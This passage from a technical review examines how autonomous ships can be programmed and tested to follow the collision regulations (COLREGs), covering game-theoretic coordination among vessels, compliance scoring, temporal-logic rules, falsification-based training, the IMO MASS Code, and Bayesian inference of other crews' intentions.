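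A regulator could refine the law in the same way. Many existing collision-avoidance programs already rank giving way above standing on, and the researchers show how to make that ranking compulsory. In the two-plan triangle, the only remaining outcome would be the one in which all three ships turn, so crews would no longer have to guess who will hold course. This looks like a good change for such encounters, because a ship that turns clears both neighbours whether or not they turn too.

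### Agreeing without revealing private aims

When several equilibria remain, the vessels must all choose the same one, even though they may not know each other's private aims. Lercher and colleagues propose a protocol called belief play. Each vessel's computer models the encounter as a local game, using its own true preferences and its beliefs about the other vessels' preferences. These beliefs must be conservative, meaning that they may omit some of another vessel's aims and priorities but must never include a priority it doesn't have. Assuming only the public law is always conservative, because owners may add to the law but not override it.

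In the true game, every vessel has its real preferences. By the theorem behind belief play, a combination of plans is an equilibrium of the true game if and only if it is an equilibrium in every vessel's local game.

A combination of plans is a true equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium of every vessel's local game. Each vessel's beliefs describe the others' real preferences with some parts left out. Adding those parts can only remove equilibria, so any true equilibrium is also an equilibrium of every local game. Conversely, suppose a combination is an equilibrium of every local game. A's game contains A's real preferences, so A's plan is a best response under them. The same holds for B and C in their own games, so the combination is a true equilibrium.

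Conservative beliefs are needed only to ensure that no true equilibrium is rejected. Suppose C ranks standing on first, but A wrongly believes that C ranks giving way first. A's computer then rejects the outcome in which A and B turn and C holds its course, although all three vessels would accept it. The mistake can't make the vessels accept a false equilibrium, because each vessel still checks its own plan against its own preferences. But enough mistakes of this kind could leave the vessels with no outcome to agree on.

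Each vessel broadcasts the equilibria of its local game, and the vessels keep only those that all of them proposed. From these they choose the one with the best total score under a public formula, which counts collisions first and breaches of the other duties second. A fixed rule breaks ties. If time runs out before they find a shared equilibrium, they can fall back on any proposal made so far. That proposal will be legal if the vessels' beliefs respect the law, though some vessel may have preferred another plan.

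In a simpler protocol, distributed iterative best response, a vessel doesn't even need to know which trajectories the others could choose. The vessels pass a single combination of plans from one to the next, and each replaces its own plan with a best response to the others. They stop when no vessel can do better by changing only its own plan. That outcome is an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, and the process may never reach it.

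### Results from seven encounters

Lercher and colleagues tested the method in simulation on seven encounters of two to four vessels. These included crossings, triangles and an overtaken ship with a crossing ship to starboard. Some involved fishing or sailing vessels. No vessels collided in the chosen equilibria. The vessels satisfied every rule in both two-vessel crossings but broke 13 duties in total in the other five encounters. All three ships in the ordinary triangle turned to starboard and broke their duties to stand on. In one four-vessel encounter, a power-driven ship failed to give way to a fishing vessel.

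The researchers audited every breach and classified all of them as "forced", meaning that the vessel had no other trajectory that would have improved its compliance with that rule without doing worse on something ranked higher or left unranked. The vessel may still have been able to keep the broken rule by breaking another of equal standing. Every breach at an equilibrium is forced by definition, because a vessel with an unforced breach would have a strictly better plan available. The audit's result is therefore not independent evidence that the method works, but the audit does give an investigator a specific reason for each breach.

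In the ordinary triangle, each vessel had 41 trajectories, which makes nearly 69,000 combinations, but only 102 were legal equilibria. The researchers then added private aims ranked below the law, first to reach the goal and then to keep the route short and quick, which left 17. Ranking giving way above standing on for one vessel reduced them to 11, and the opposite ranking for another left 6. In a triangle with a fishing vessel, the researchers instead changed the law to put duties towards vessels with higher priority under Rule 18 first. This removed the legal equilibria in which a power-driven ship failed to give way to the fishing vessel, reducing the total from 92 to 50.

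The two protocols needed very different numbers of messages. Each message in the table contains one combination of plans, and the figures for iterative best response are averages over 15 runs:

| Encounter | Belief play | One run of iterative best response | Runs needed to find the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 159 | 11.4 | 2 to 5 |
| Overtaken ship with a crossing ship | 22 | 11.4 | 6 to 10 |
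| Four vessels with different priorities | 124 | 17.6 | 6 to 10 |
| Four vessels, "gauntlet" | 271 | 16.8 | More than 20 |

A single run of iterative best response takes far fewer messages than belief play, but it did not find the best equilibrium in any of the four encounters. Restarting it from other combinations improves the result but removes much of this advantage. In the triangle, five runs would take about 57 messages, still far fewer than belief play. For the overtaken ship, six to ten runs would take roughly 70 to 115 messages, compared with 22 for belief play. In the gauntlet, 20 runs would take more messages than belief play, and they still fell slightly short of the best result.

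### Identifying a vessel that ignores the rules

An investigator can use the same legal preferences to tell whether a vessel refused to cooperate. The investigator checks whether the vessel could have chosen a plan that was strictly better under the law than the one it carried out, given what the other vessels did. If so, the vessel is a defector. The investigator needs only public information, since private aims can't excuse an illegal plan.

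Lercher and colleagues tried this in four cases. In each, one vessel went straight to its goal at full speed while the others responded legally. The test identified the defector in three cases: one ship in the triangle, and the overtaken and overtaking ships in the other encounter. It correctly did not flag the crossing ship, which had to stand on for both of its neighbours. Although that ship's program ignored the rules, going straight ahead was what the law required, and the ship followed the same trajectory as in the best equilibrium.

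A vessel can still exploit this tolerance by committing early to the legal outcome that suits it best and leaving the others to adapt. In the two-plan triangle, C could hold its course every time. Once A and B have turned, holding course is legal, so the test wouldn't flag C. The researchers' test did flag the triangle ship that went straight ahead, so at least one of its other trajectories was better under the law. Whether a vessel counts as a defector can therefore depend on which trajectories the investigator includes.

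### Limits of the method and two rivals

The method is also hard to scale because it depends on a fixed list of trajectories. The researchers found the equilibria by checking every combination, and adding a fourth vessel with 41 trajectories to the triangle encounter would raise the number of combinations from about 69,000 to 2.8 million. Their largest encounter had about 165,000 combinations. They suggest that faster solvers could use the structure of the encounters. They haven't yet run the method in real time or on real vessels.

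Each vessel also commits to a complete trajectory before the encounter begins. The simulations therefore leave out the later stages of Rule 17, in which a stand-on vessel responds to a ship that fails to give way. The researchers want vessels to solve the game again as an encounter develops and to learn about the others' preferences from their movements. The vessels' beliefs could not become too specific, or the theorem would no longer apply.

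Belief play also assumes that every vessel receives every proposal. If C misses some, it may settle on a different equilibrium from A and B. A crewed ship without suitable equipment would send no proposals, so for now the method suits groups of autonomous vessels better than mixed traffic.

*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) avoids messages between vessels by having each simulated vessel manoeuvre for the first conflict it detects. In 2,000 two-vessel encounters, there were no collisions when both vessels used the model. When one vessel followed a fixed track instead, about 3 to 4 per cent of encounters ended in a collision, depending on the type of ship. A six-vessel example ran smoothly, but it consisted of two head-on meetings and a crossing, so it didn't test what happens when one vessel's duties conflict.

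The order of detection is a poor way to choose between such duties. If A's program detects B first, A holds its course and may have time to give way to C afterwards, but if it detects C first, A may turn straight into B's path. In the symmetrical triangle, all the conflicts appear at once, so there is no order to use. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to build an efficient emergency controller for every possible conflict among more than two vessels. However, their approach is usable around human crews because a vessel only needs to observe its neighbours. Other planners that work without messages try to predict what those crews will do.

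A central planner can also coordinate the ships. In *Multi-Agent Maritime Traffic Simulator* (Grgičević, 2024), a shore centre calculates an equilibrium for all the ships at once and sends each one its waypoints, so the ships don't need to exchange proposals or guess which equilibrium the others have chosen. But the centre balances collision risk, compliance with the rules and efficiency using adjustable weights, and different weights produce different routes, so an investigator would find it harder to say which legal duty had justified a particular turn. The centre also has to track every nearby ship and reach its crew in time, which is more realistic in a port approach with a traffic service than on the open sea.

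## Turning the rules into code

A programmer who writes collision-avoidance software has to turn words such as "early" and "substantial" into numbers, and the COLREGs contain few of them. Some researchers score a ship's track after an encounter. Others write the rules as logical formulas, or build them into the programs that choose a ship's course. All these methods need thresholds, and teams have chosen different ones, so a manoeuvre can pass one team's test and fail another's.

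### Words without numbers

The COLREGs are exact about geometry and equipment, such as the angle at which overtaking begins and the lights a ship carries, but much vaguer about judgement. Rule 16 requires "early and substantial action", Rule 19 requires action in "ample time", and Rule 2 holds crews to "the ordinary practice of seamen" without describing it.

The rules set no distance even for "restricted visibility". Porathe points out that the term refers to what human eyes can see, while an autonomous ship may also have infrared cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so it might easily track a vessel that fog hides from a person. Its program still has to estimate what a person could see, because under the fog rule neither vessel has to keep its course and speed. Porathe suggests comparing radar and camera images, since a vessel that appears only on radar may be inside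 a fog bank.

He also suggests looking for the missing numbers in AIS records. A programmer could study one stretch of water and work out how early ships usually turn there, by how much, and how large a zone they keep clear around themselves. But these records show what crews do, which can differ from what the rules require. An officer on a ferry that crossed between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn at more than 30 knots told Porathe that his crew kept out of everyone's way because their ship was fast and manoeuvrable. A program trained on such tracks might learn that fast ferries always give way, and then misjudge one that stands on as the rules require.

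### Scoring a ship's track

Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, took their thresholds from court decisions and mariners' practice. They objected that many engineers claimed compliance with the COLREGs without defining it. For example, one earlier planner never turned to port in a head-on meeting, but it did not favour turns large enough for another crew to notice.

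Their program takes the vessels' positions, courses and speeds, works out which rule applied to each vessel, and gives each a safety score and a compliance score, both from 0 to 100 per cent. It can run afterwards on position logs or live from the shore, as the researchers did during trials on the water.

The program classifies an encounter by two angles: the direction of the other ship from own ship's bow, and the direction of own ship from the other's bow. By default, it treats a meeting as head-on if both are under 13°. A test that uses only the first angle can give the two ships different answers. If they use both angles, they have the same pair of numbers and will agree as long as they also use the same limit. Each ship needs to know the other's heading, which in a current may differ from the other's course over the ground.

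The safety score depends on how close the ships came. It is 100 per cent at or beyond a preferred distance and falls to zero at a distance that counts as a collision, with two steps in between. An evaluator can also give a lower score for passing ahead of a ship than for passing astern at the same distance. The mariners who advised the judge in the *FMG Sydney* case drew the same distinction.

For a give-way vessel, the compliance score also falls if the vessel acts late. If D is the largest deduction the evaluator allows, the program deducts

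D × (range at detection − range at the turn) / range at detection

In the crossing of ships A and B, A first detected B at 11.3 miles and turned at 7.1. With D set at 40 per cent, A loses 15 per cent of its score, although it turned 20 minutes before the ships would have collided. With a worse radar that first detected B at 8 miles, A would have lost only about 5 per cent for the same turn. The formula therefore penalises ships for having good sensors, unless the evaluator uses one standard detection range for every ship.

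Woerner and colleagues treat a turn of 30° as large enough for another crew to notice. They report that the minimum is 35° in case law and often 30° in common practice, including the standing orders of a US Coast Guard cutter and a US Navy submarine. Below 30°, the calculated penalty rises evenly to 50 per cent for no turn, but by default the program ignores any penalty under 30 per cent. With the settings as printed, a give-way ship that keeps its speed and turns 13° loses nothing for the small turn. If it turns 11°, it is penalized both for the small turn and for not slowing down, and keeps only about a third of its score.

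In a head-on meeting, the score also depends on how the ships pass. Let α be the direction of own ship from the other's bow at the closest point, and β the direction of the other ship from own ship's bow, with angles to port counted as negative. One version multiplies the score by

[(sin α − 1)/2]² × [(sin β − 1)/2]²

If the ships pass exactly port to port, both angles are −90° and the factor is 1. If they pass starboard to starboard, the factor is 0. If own ship turns late, the other ship may be directly to its port while own ship is only 30° off the other's port bow, which gives a factor of 0.56.

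A stand-on vessel loses points for changing course by more than 2° or speed by more than 0.2 metres per second. If B turned 10°, it would lose about 14 of its 100 points. The program shouldn't penalise B for slowing to pick up a pilot, but a recorded track doesn't show why a ship slowed. Woerner and colleagues acknowledge that they need a better way to represent what a vessel would have done without the encounter.

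The researchers suggest that regulators could use the scores in a "road test" for autonomous vessels, and that insurers could use them to set policies or determine fault. The insurance use would need more evidence, because the researchers did not check whether courts or experienced mariners would rank the manoeuvres in the same order.

### Writing a rule as a formula

A score combines many features of an encounter, while a formula in temporal logic specifies exactly which sequences of events comply. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, use this formula, lightly simplified here, for a power-driven vessel that must give way:

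G[0, T] ( persistent encounter ⇒ F[t_p, t_p + t_m] (manoeuvre) ∧ F[t_p, t_p + 2t_m] (¬ velocity obstacle) )

G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment", both within the period in brackets. The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". T is the length of the run, 20 minutes. The persistence time t_p is 60 seconds and the manoeuvring time t_m is 75 seconds. A velocity obstacle is the set of relative velocities that would bring two vessels too close together. Here, "too close" means within 1,800 metres, just under a nautical mile, when the vessels are less than seven minutes apart at their relative speed.

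The formula means that if, at any moment of the run, an encounter begins and lasts for a minute, the ship must make the required turn within the next 75 seconds and, within the next 150 seconds, be on a course and speed that no longer lead to a close approach. The required turn is 20° to starboard in a crossing or head-on meeting. An overtaking ship may turn either way.

The last part prevents a ship from complying by making a turn that still leaves the ships too close. Suppose A and B are still on their collision course, 2.5 miles apart and seven minutes from colliding, when the encounter first meets the formula's definition. A minute later, a 20° turn by A would meet the requirement to manoeuvre, but the ships would pass less than 0.4 miles apart. A would need to turn about 55° to meet the distance requirement as well.

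However, the formula sets a late standard for "early" action. Salter estimates that most mariners would already have turned at least five minutes before it detects the encounter. The formula also compares the ship's heading only with its heading when the encounter became persistent, so four turns of 5° count the same as one of 20° if the ship makes them quickly enough, although Rule 8 discourages a series of small turns.

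A formula can also give a margin, called its robustness, which is positive if the ship complies and negative if it doesn't. Müller and colleagues express every margin in seconds so that angles, distances and speeds are comparable. The simulated ship can turn at up to 0.015 radians per second, so a 30° turn exceeds the 20° requirement by about 12 seconds, the time needed to turn the extra 10°. Not turning falls short by about 23 seconds. When "and" joins two conditions, the result is the smaller of their margins. "At every moment" gives the smallest margin over time, and "at some moment" gives the largest.

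An "if … then" formula is also true whenever the "if" part is false. A ship that never gets into an encounter therefore complies perfectly, so a high overall compliance rate may be weak evidence of how well a ship gives way. For this reason, Müller and colleagues also report a separate compliance rate for runs with an encounter.

### Training a ship on the encounters it fails

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a way of choosing actions, by trial and error from numerical rewards. Müller and colleagues reward a simulated ship for reaching its goal and penalise it for violating the formula or coming too close to another vessel. The policy can therefore break a rule when the reward for progress outweighs the penalty. The program also learns only from the encounters in its training, and those in which it breaks the rules may be rare.

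The researchers therefore use falsification, a search for cases in which a system breaks its specification. In each round of training, an optimiser generates 16 scenarios and tries up to 320 ways of steering the other vessel in each, looking for one that makes the current policy break the formula. The search must first produce an encounter, and then it reduces the margin by which the policy satisfies the formula as far as it can. Once an encounter is under way, the other vessel must follow the rules itself, so it can't force a violation by ramming. The scenarios are added to a pool of 1,024 that the policy trains on.

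The researchers compared this with training on random scenarios, using ten training runs for each method and three different optimisers for falsification. They then tested the resulting policies on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 from the falsification pools:

| | Trained on random scenarios | Trained with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| **Random tests:** complied, counting runs without an encounter | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
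| **Random tests:** met an encounter | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| **Random tests:** complied when there was an encounter | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| **Random tests:** reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| **Falsification tests:** complied when there was an encounter | 35.9% | At least 71.7% |

The methods hardly differ in the first row, because most runs had no encounter. Among runs with an encounter, falsification roughly halved the violation rate. The gap is larger in the last row, but those scenarios came from the same pools the falsification-trained policies had learned from. The random tests are better evidence, because the other policy had trained on scenarios of that kind and still did worse.

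The improvement came with a serious drawback, since the falsification-trained ships reached their goals less than half the time. Some may have run out of time, because they make wider detours and have only 20 minutes to reach a goal 8 to 12 kilometres from the start. They also still broke the rule in about one encounter in ten. Müller and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard that overrides any action that would break the rules. Their study covers only the three give-way duties between two power-driven vessels in open water and leaves out the stand-on duty.

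### Building the rules into a planner as limits

A planner can instead treat the rules as constraints, which it may not break to shorten the route. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that applies such constraints ten times a second. For each vessel whose DCPA and TCPA are below set limits, the planner works out which of own ship's velocities would lead to a collision. These velocities form a cone, which is widened to allow for errors in the other vessel's estimated position and velocity. Velocities on either side of the cone would avoid a collision, and the COLREGs determine which side the planner must use. In a head-on meeting, for example, it must choose a velocity on the starboard side.

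The planner then solves

minimise |v − v_ref|, subject to Av ≤ b

Here v is the new velocity and v_ref is the velocity the ship would choose if nothing were in its way. The inequalities Av ≤ b represent the edges of the cones and the ship's top speed. A computer can solve this problem very quickly because the permitted velocities form a single region without dents or holes.

The same planner also keeps the ship out of shallow water. Shoals have irregular shapes that don't fit this calculation, so a separate program covers each one with as few circles as it can while limiting how much deep water they include. The planner then treats the circles as stationary obstacles. In two examples, the excess was 33 and 30 per cent of the shoal's area, and a finer grid reduced it to 23 and 25 per cent. Including some deep water is a safe error in open water, but in a narrow channel the circles could block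 a usable route.

Patil and colleagues report two simulated voyages past shoals, each to a goal 7,000 metres away. On the first, the ship met another vessel head-on. On the second, it met one head-on and another crossing from starboard. It came no closer than 552 metres to another vessel on the first voyage and 597 metres on the second, and on both it travelled about 12 per cent further than the straight-line distance. Each calculation took less than 6 milliseconds.

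The researchers describe both voyages as compliant, but 552 metres is about 0.3 nautical miles, well under both the 1,800 metres that Müller and colleagues require and the Nautical Institute guideline. The planner also chooses the permitted velocity closest to its preferred velocity, so nothing makes it turn further than it must. The resulting manoeuvre may be safe but hard for another crew to see. Woerner and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier planner that used the same kind of cone.

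Strict constraints can also leave no permitted velocity, for example when two vessels and a shoal block every direction. The planner then outputs a stop command. Stopping is a poor last resort for a large ship at short range, as *Fu Shan Hai*'s master found.

### Monitoring an encounter in waves

All these methods must detect when an encounter has begun, which is harder when waves push both ships about. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that accounts for every position, heading and speed the other vessel might plausibly have over the next few seconds. It uses formulas like those of Müller and colleagues, but calculates the highest and lowest margins across this range. It raises an alarm once the highest margin is positive, meaning at least one plausible future would count as an encounter.

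To find the range, the researchers drove model ships across a laboratory pool about 100 times, with and without waves, and measured how far the ships strayed from a computer model's predictions. They put the largest deviations into a simulator and used 1,500 simulated runs to build each range and another 1,500 to check it. The other vessel should leave its predicted range at most about 4.5 per cent of the time if conditions resemble those in the pool.

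They then tested the monitor on a one-metre model tug, which had to avoid a 2.6-metre model drillship. When the alarm went off, the tug turned about 46° to starboard. They compared this monitor with one that used TCPA and the other vessel's direction, and with one that applied the same formulas to a single predicted track. Each monitor had 40 encounters, half of them in waves. The totals here come from the rates the paper reports:

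| Monitor | Encounters missed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| TCPA and direction | 1 | 1 |
| Formulas with one predicted track | 5 | 5 |
| Formulas with a range of possible futures | 0 | 0 |

Considering a range of possible futures clearly worked better than relying on one predicted track. In head-on meetings, the tug began to turn about three seconds earlier on average, which is a long time in a test area of 4 by 7 metres. The comparison with TCPA is much less certain, because one collision in 40 could easily be chance. Dietrich and colleagues also found that the TCPA monitor sometimes reacted too early and sometimes too late, depending on which way the tug was initially pointing.

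Every trial was designed to produce an encounter, so the results don't show how often the monitor would raise an alarm when the ships were going to pass clear. One dangerous possibility is enough to set it off. The monitor looked only 2.5 seconds ahead. A full-size ship's monitor would need to look several minutes ahead, and the other vessel could be in many more places by then. The alarm might go off so often that the ship would keep making turns nobody else could explain.

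### The missing human observer

When a ship passes one of these tests, its movements have met the chosen thresholds in the encounters that the testers selected. This is useful evidence, especially when a program has searched for encounters that the ship would fail. But none of these studies put a person on the bridge of the other ship. In the simulations of Müller and colleagues, the other vessel holds its course or turns as its role under the rules requires. The simulations don't include a master who hesitates because he can't tell what the first ship is doing, as happened on *Ice Rose*.

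The 30° threshold is meant to approximate what that observer would notice. Whether a crew notice a turn also depends on the range, the light and how the ship was moving before. Researchers could test this directly by putting navigators in a simulator, showing them the autonomous ship's approach, and recording when they notice its turn and on which side they expect it to pass.

People also expect things that the COLREGs don't require. Woerner and colleagues mention the informal "Law of Gross Tonnage", by which small craft keep out of the way of large ships even when they have the right of way. A small autonomous boat that kept its course and speed in front of a container ship could get full marks for compliance and still surprise the ship's officer on watch. Porathe therefore wants autonomous ships to behave in a humanlike way, even when their software could find a cleverer manoeuvre.

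The tests also cover only part of the rulebook. Woerner and colleagues divide compliance into 11 categories, including lookout, lights, sound signals, restricted visibility and communication between vessels. Their algorithms score only one of these, encounters between vessels in sight of each other, and only for power-driven vessels. They recommend that anyone claiming compliance name the categories covered. They also assume that the evaluator knows every vessel's position perfectly, so a good score doesn't show that the ship could detect the other vessel for itself.

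### Whether the rules themselves should contain numbers

If the COLREGs specified how early a ship must turn and by how much, every manufacturer could program the same limits and every regulator could test them. At present, one team treats a meeting as head-on within 5°, another within 10° and a third within 13°. One team accepts a turn of 20°, while another requires 30°. The differences in head-on limits matter less than they seem to, because the give-way vessel in a crossing should usually turn to starboard too.

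Differences in timing could do more harm. Suppose B's program follows the practice Salter describes, by which A should have turned 12 minutes before the collision. A's program uses the formula of Müller and colleagues, by which no encounter begins until seven minutes before. B's program classifies A as not giving way and slows B down. A's program, working as designed, then turns A to pass astern of B, but B is no longer moving out of the way as fast as A's program predicted. *Gdynia* had the same problem when *Fu Shan Hai* slowed down.

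Porathe accepts that putting numbers in the rules would greatly help programmers, but argues against it. The text would have to be very long and would still not cover every situation. Acting at a given distance may be early enough in a port but far too late on the open sea. Ships' performance and crews' training also change over time, and courts need room to distinguish good seamanship from negligence. In the *Kiveli* case, the English Court of Appeal recently declined to replace "nearly ahead" with a fixed angle.

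Another reason for caution about fixed limits is that a program that has to turn at least 20°, and loses time by turning further, will tend to turn exactly 20°. A judge can ask whether the other crew could have noticed that turn in the conditions at the time. Fixed limits would also apply to people in small boats who have no instruments to check that they are complying.

Porathe proposes keeping the law general and making the algorithms precise. Programmers would derive their numbers from AIS data and large simulations, and courts would continue to judge the result. He sees advantages in a program that keeps learning in service, as a junior officer does, but he doubts that the IMO would accept one and expects it to insist on certified software that behaves in a predetermined way.

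This position is persuasive for the treaty, but it doesn't prevent the clash between A and B, because each manufacturer could choose different precise numbers. A shared technical standard could prevent it by setting default limits for different waters and ship types. The standard could apply only to autonomous ships and be easier to change than a treaty. Woerner and colleagues similarly propose that certifying authorities set the thresholds and adjust them to local custom. But too much local adjustment would bring the problem back, because ships move between regions.

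### The MASS Code

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous cargo ships, the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The code is goal-based, meaning it sets out goals, functional requirements and expected performance without prescribing a particular technology, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026). It applies to each autonomous or remotely controlled function separately, so a crewed ship can come under it if a computer does the steering. Approval requires a risk assessment.

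The Code supplements the COLREGs and other existing conventions. IMO states that autonomous ships must also comply with the other mandatory IMO instruments that apply to them, so words such as "early" and "substantial" still apply to a ship steered by software. A human master also remains responsible for the ship at all times. The master may be ashore, but DNV notes that he must be able to intervene. A master who takes over during an encounter needs time to understand it, which is another reason for the software to act early.

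The COLREGs also require a lookout by hearing as well as by sight, and it is still unclear how to test an autonomous ship's hearing. Woerner and colleagues propose that the ship should have working microphones above the waterline at all times, which sonar may supplement but never replace. They don't specify how far away the ship must recognise five short blasts, or how reliably. Without a common standard for hearing whistle signals and understanding radio calls, two authorities could accept very different equipment as meeting the same goal.

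Governments and companies will next collect data from autonomous ships in operation, in what is called an experience-building phase. The committee drafted a framework for this phase at its May session, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. IMO plans for the committee to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to develop that framework. Work on a mandatory code will follow in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030.

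DNV reports that the mandatory code will start in January 2032 at the earliest, and that the committee may have to revisit the timetable. The trial phase could provide evidence for shared thresholds, particularly if it records when autonomous ships turned, by how much, and how nearby crews responded. But the committee can adopt the mandatory code before that phase ends.

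## Inferring what another vessel intends

A ship can meet every threshold in its program and still misjudge what the other ship is about to do. Forecasts of the distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) and the time until it (TCPA) assume that both ships hold course and speed. But when there is a risk of collision, the COLREGs require at least one of them to manoeuvre, so these forecasts are least reliable when a crew most needs them.

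In the crossing of ships A and B, B's computer forecasts a collision until A turns, and the projected passing distance then jumps to 3.5 miles. The forecast can also mislead partway through a turn. When *Gdynia* began turning to pass astern of *Fu Shan Hai*, the projected distance fell, so an officer watching only that number would have thought the turn was increasing the risk of collision.

Programs trained on past AIS tracks can predict some turns that a straight-line projection misses. However, Alam, Rodrigues-Jr and Spadon (2025) point out in *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* that these programs mostly forecast one vessel at a time and overlook the navigation rules and the way vessels respond to each other. A single forecast can also average two different futures. If vessel A is equally likely to hold its course or turn 60°, the average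 is a 30° turn, which its crew may not be considering. The review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) argues for allowing for several plausible futures and estimating what a vessel is likely to do as well as where it will go.

### How early ships turn and how closely they pass

A program can't tell that a ship is late to give way unless it knows when ships normally act. Hagen, Knutsen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of COLREG-relevant parameters from historical AIS-data*, looked for the answer in several years of records from three areas off Norway. They identified 28,421 encounters and kept 782 in which a ship had clearly manoeuvred to avoid another:

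| | Crossing | Overtaking | Head-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Encounters** | 110 | 230 | 442 |
| **Mean TCPA when the manoeuvre began** | 41 min | 40 min | 28 min |
| **The same, where land covered at least 10% of the area** | 18 min | 14 min | 14 min |
| **Mean passing distance** | 886 m | 1,007 m | 597 m |
| **Common size of turn** | 5–30° (76% of ships) | 5–25° (76%) | 5–15° (66%) |

Ships in open water acted far earlier than Salter's 12-minute minimum for most mariners. Even near land, their average times were about twice the seven minutes at which the formula of Müller and colleagues first detects an encounter. But the ships passed closer than the guidelines suggest. In head-on encounters, they passed about a third of a nautical mile apart on average, while the Nautical Institute recommends a mile in restricted waters.

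The turns were also small, with 99 per cent of those in head-on meetings under 30°, the size that Woerner and colleagues treat as large enough for another crew to notice. A small turn made half an hour ahead can open as much distance as a large one made late, so these crews did not need to turn further to stay safe. But their turns were harder to see, and a program that waits for a 30° turn before concluding that a ship is giving way would misjudge most of these ships. Speed is even less informative, since only 27 of the 782 ships changed it by more than about two knots.

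These records can't show how often crews break the rules, because Hagen and colleagues kept only encounters in which the give-way vessel manoeuvred as the COLREGs prescribe. They also excluded turns to port in crossings and head-on meetings, since the crews might have agreed on them by radio.

Less selective data show more variety in how ships pass each other. *Incorporating Probabilistic Mutual Interactions in Simulation-Based Safety Evaluation* (Ishii and Tamaru, 2026) fits a model to a week of AIS data from ships of 80 metres or more off eastern Japan, on opposite or nearly opposite courses. The model predicts on which side two ships will pass. When the ships are heading straight for a collision, it gives a 34 per cent chance of their passing starboard to starboard, although the head-on rule has both turn to starboard and pass port to port. The chance reaches 50 per cent when they are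 already due to pass starboard to starboard about 0.12 miles apart, and it is lower for longer ships.

The model predicts the correct side 91 per cent of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers randomly assigned individual 30-second samples to the training and test data, so both could contain samples from the same encounter. The data also show how ships eventually passed, but not which way each crew first meant to turn. In simulation, the model sometimes produced the dangerous combination of one ship turning to starboard and the other to port.

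### What the other crew might believe

When a ship holds its course though it should give way, its crew may plan to turn later, think the other ship must give way, or not have noticed the other ship. Rothmund, Tengesdal and colleagues (2022), in *Intention modeling and inference for autonomous collision avoidance at sea*, built a program that assigns probabilities to several such explanations and updates them as the ship moves. The program uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, and measures some of those variables again at each time step.

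Earlier methods generally judged the other ship's intentions from own ship's reading of the encounter. The network runs from the other ship's point of view, so it can represent a crew who disagree about their role. Mahipala, Tengesdal and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of an Intention-Aware Probabilistic Framework for Trajectory Prediction*, extended it to include shallow water and the other ship's next waypoint. These are the main hidden variables in the extended version, with the probabilities the program starts from:

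| Hidden variable | Starting probabilities |
|---|---|
| What kind of encounter the crew think they are in | Follow the measured type of encounter |
| Whether they act as if their ship has higher, similar or lower priority | 5%, 90%, 5% |
| How long before the closest approach they count as ample time | Centred on 42 minutes, with a standard deviation of 19 |
| What passing distance they consider safe | Centred on 808 m, with a standard deviation of 430 |
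| How far ahead of another ship they consider it safe to cross | Centred on 1,411 m, with a standard deviation of 472 |
| Whether they mean to follow the COLREGs when they manoeuvre | 98% yes |
| Whether they are acting in some way the model leaves out | 1% yes |

The program measures DCPA, TCPA, the side on which the ships are due to pass, and any change in the other ship's course or speed since the encounter began. It then tests whether these measurements are compatible with each combination of hidden values. For a ship whose crew believe they must give way, the central part of the test is

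gives way correctly = correct evasive manoeuvre ∨ turning now ∨ (TCPA > ample time ∧ stands on correctly)

where ∨ means "or". In other words, a crew who mean to give way may hold their course for now, as long as they still have what they consider ample time.

At each step the program assumes that the ship's behaviour is compatible with its crew's intentions, and uses Bayes' theorem to infer those intentions. Suppose A is 12 minutes from colliding with B and still heading north. If its crew accepted that they must give way and counted 20 minutes as ample time, they would already have turned. They may instead count ten minutes as ample, or think B has to keep clear, so the program raises the probability of both explanations. The forecasts differ, because a crew who count ten minutes as ample will soon turn to starboard, while a crew who think B has to keep clear will hold their course.

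The extended version adds two conditions. A ship may also pass the test by heading for its next waypoint, if that takes it clear of the other ship, and it must keep a safe distance from shallow water unless its crew intend to approach it:

compatible = (avoids correctly ∨ navigates correctly) ∧ (clear of the ground ∨ means to approach it)

The program needs to know the waypoint, which it could get from historical AIS data or from route exchange.

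To make a forecast, the program draws several tracks that the other ship might follow, each starting with a different change of course. It calculates the probability that each track is compatible with the intentions it has inferred, then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent. If three starboard turns and one straight track are all fully compatible, each gets 25 per cent, so a starboard turn appears three times as likely as holding course only because the program drew three versions of it. The percentages are therefore better for ruling tracks out than for predicting which of the remaining ones a crew will choose.

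### When a stand-on vessel has waited long enough

Under Rule 17, B may act once it becomes apparent that A isn't taking appropriate action. A simplified version of the network's calculation can show how B's doubts should grow. This version uses invented numbers and assumes that A either intends to give way or doesn't.

B's program starts with a 0.9 probability that A will give way. At 12 minutes before the collision, A hasn't turned. Some ships that will give way turn later than this, so the program gives this observation a probability of 0.3 if A will give way and 0.95 if it won't. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability that A will give way is

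(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.74

At 8 minutes A still hasn't turned, which is much harder to reconcile with giving way:

| Time before collision | Chance of still no turn if A will give way | Chance if it won't | Probability that A will give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.90 |
| 12 minutes | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 8 minutes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.24 |

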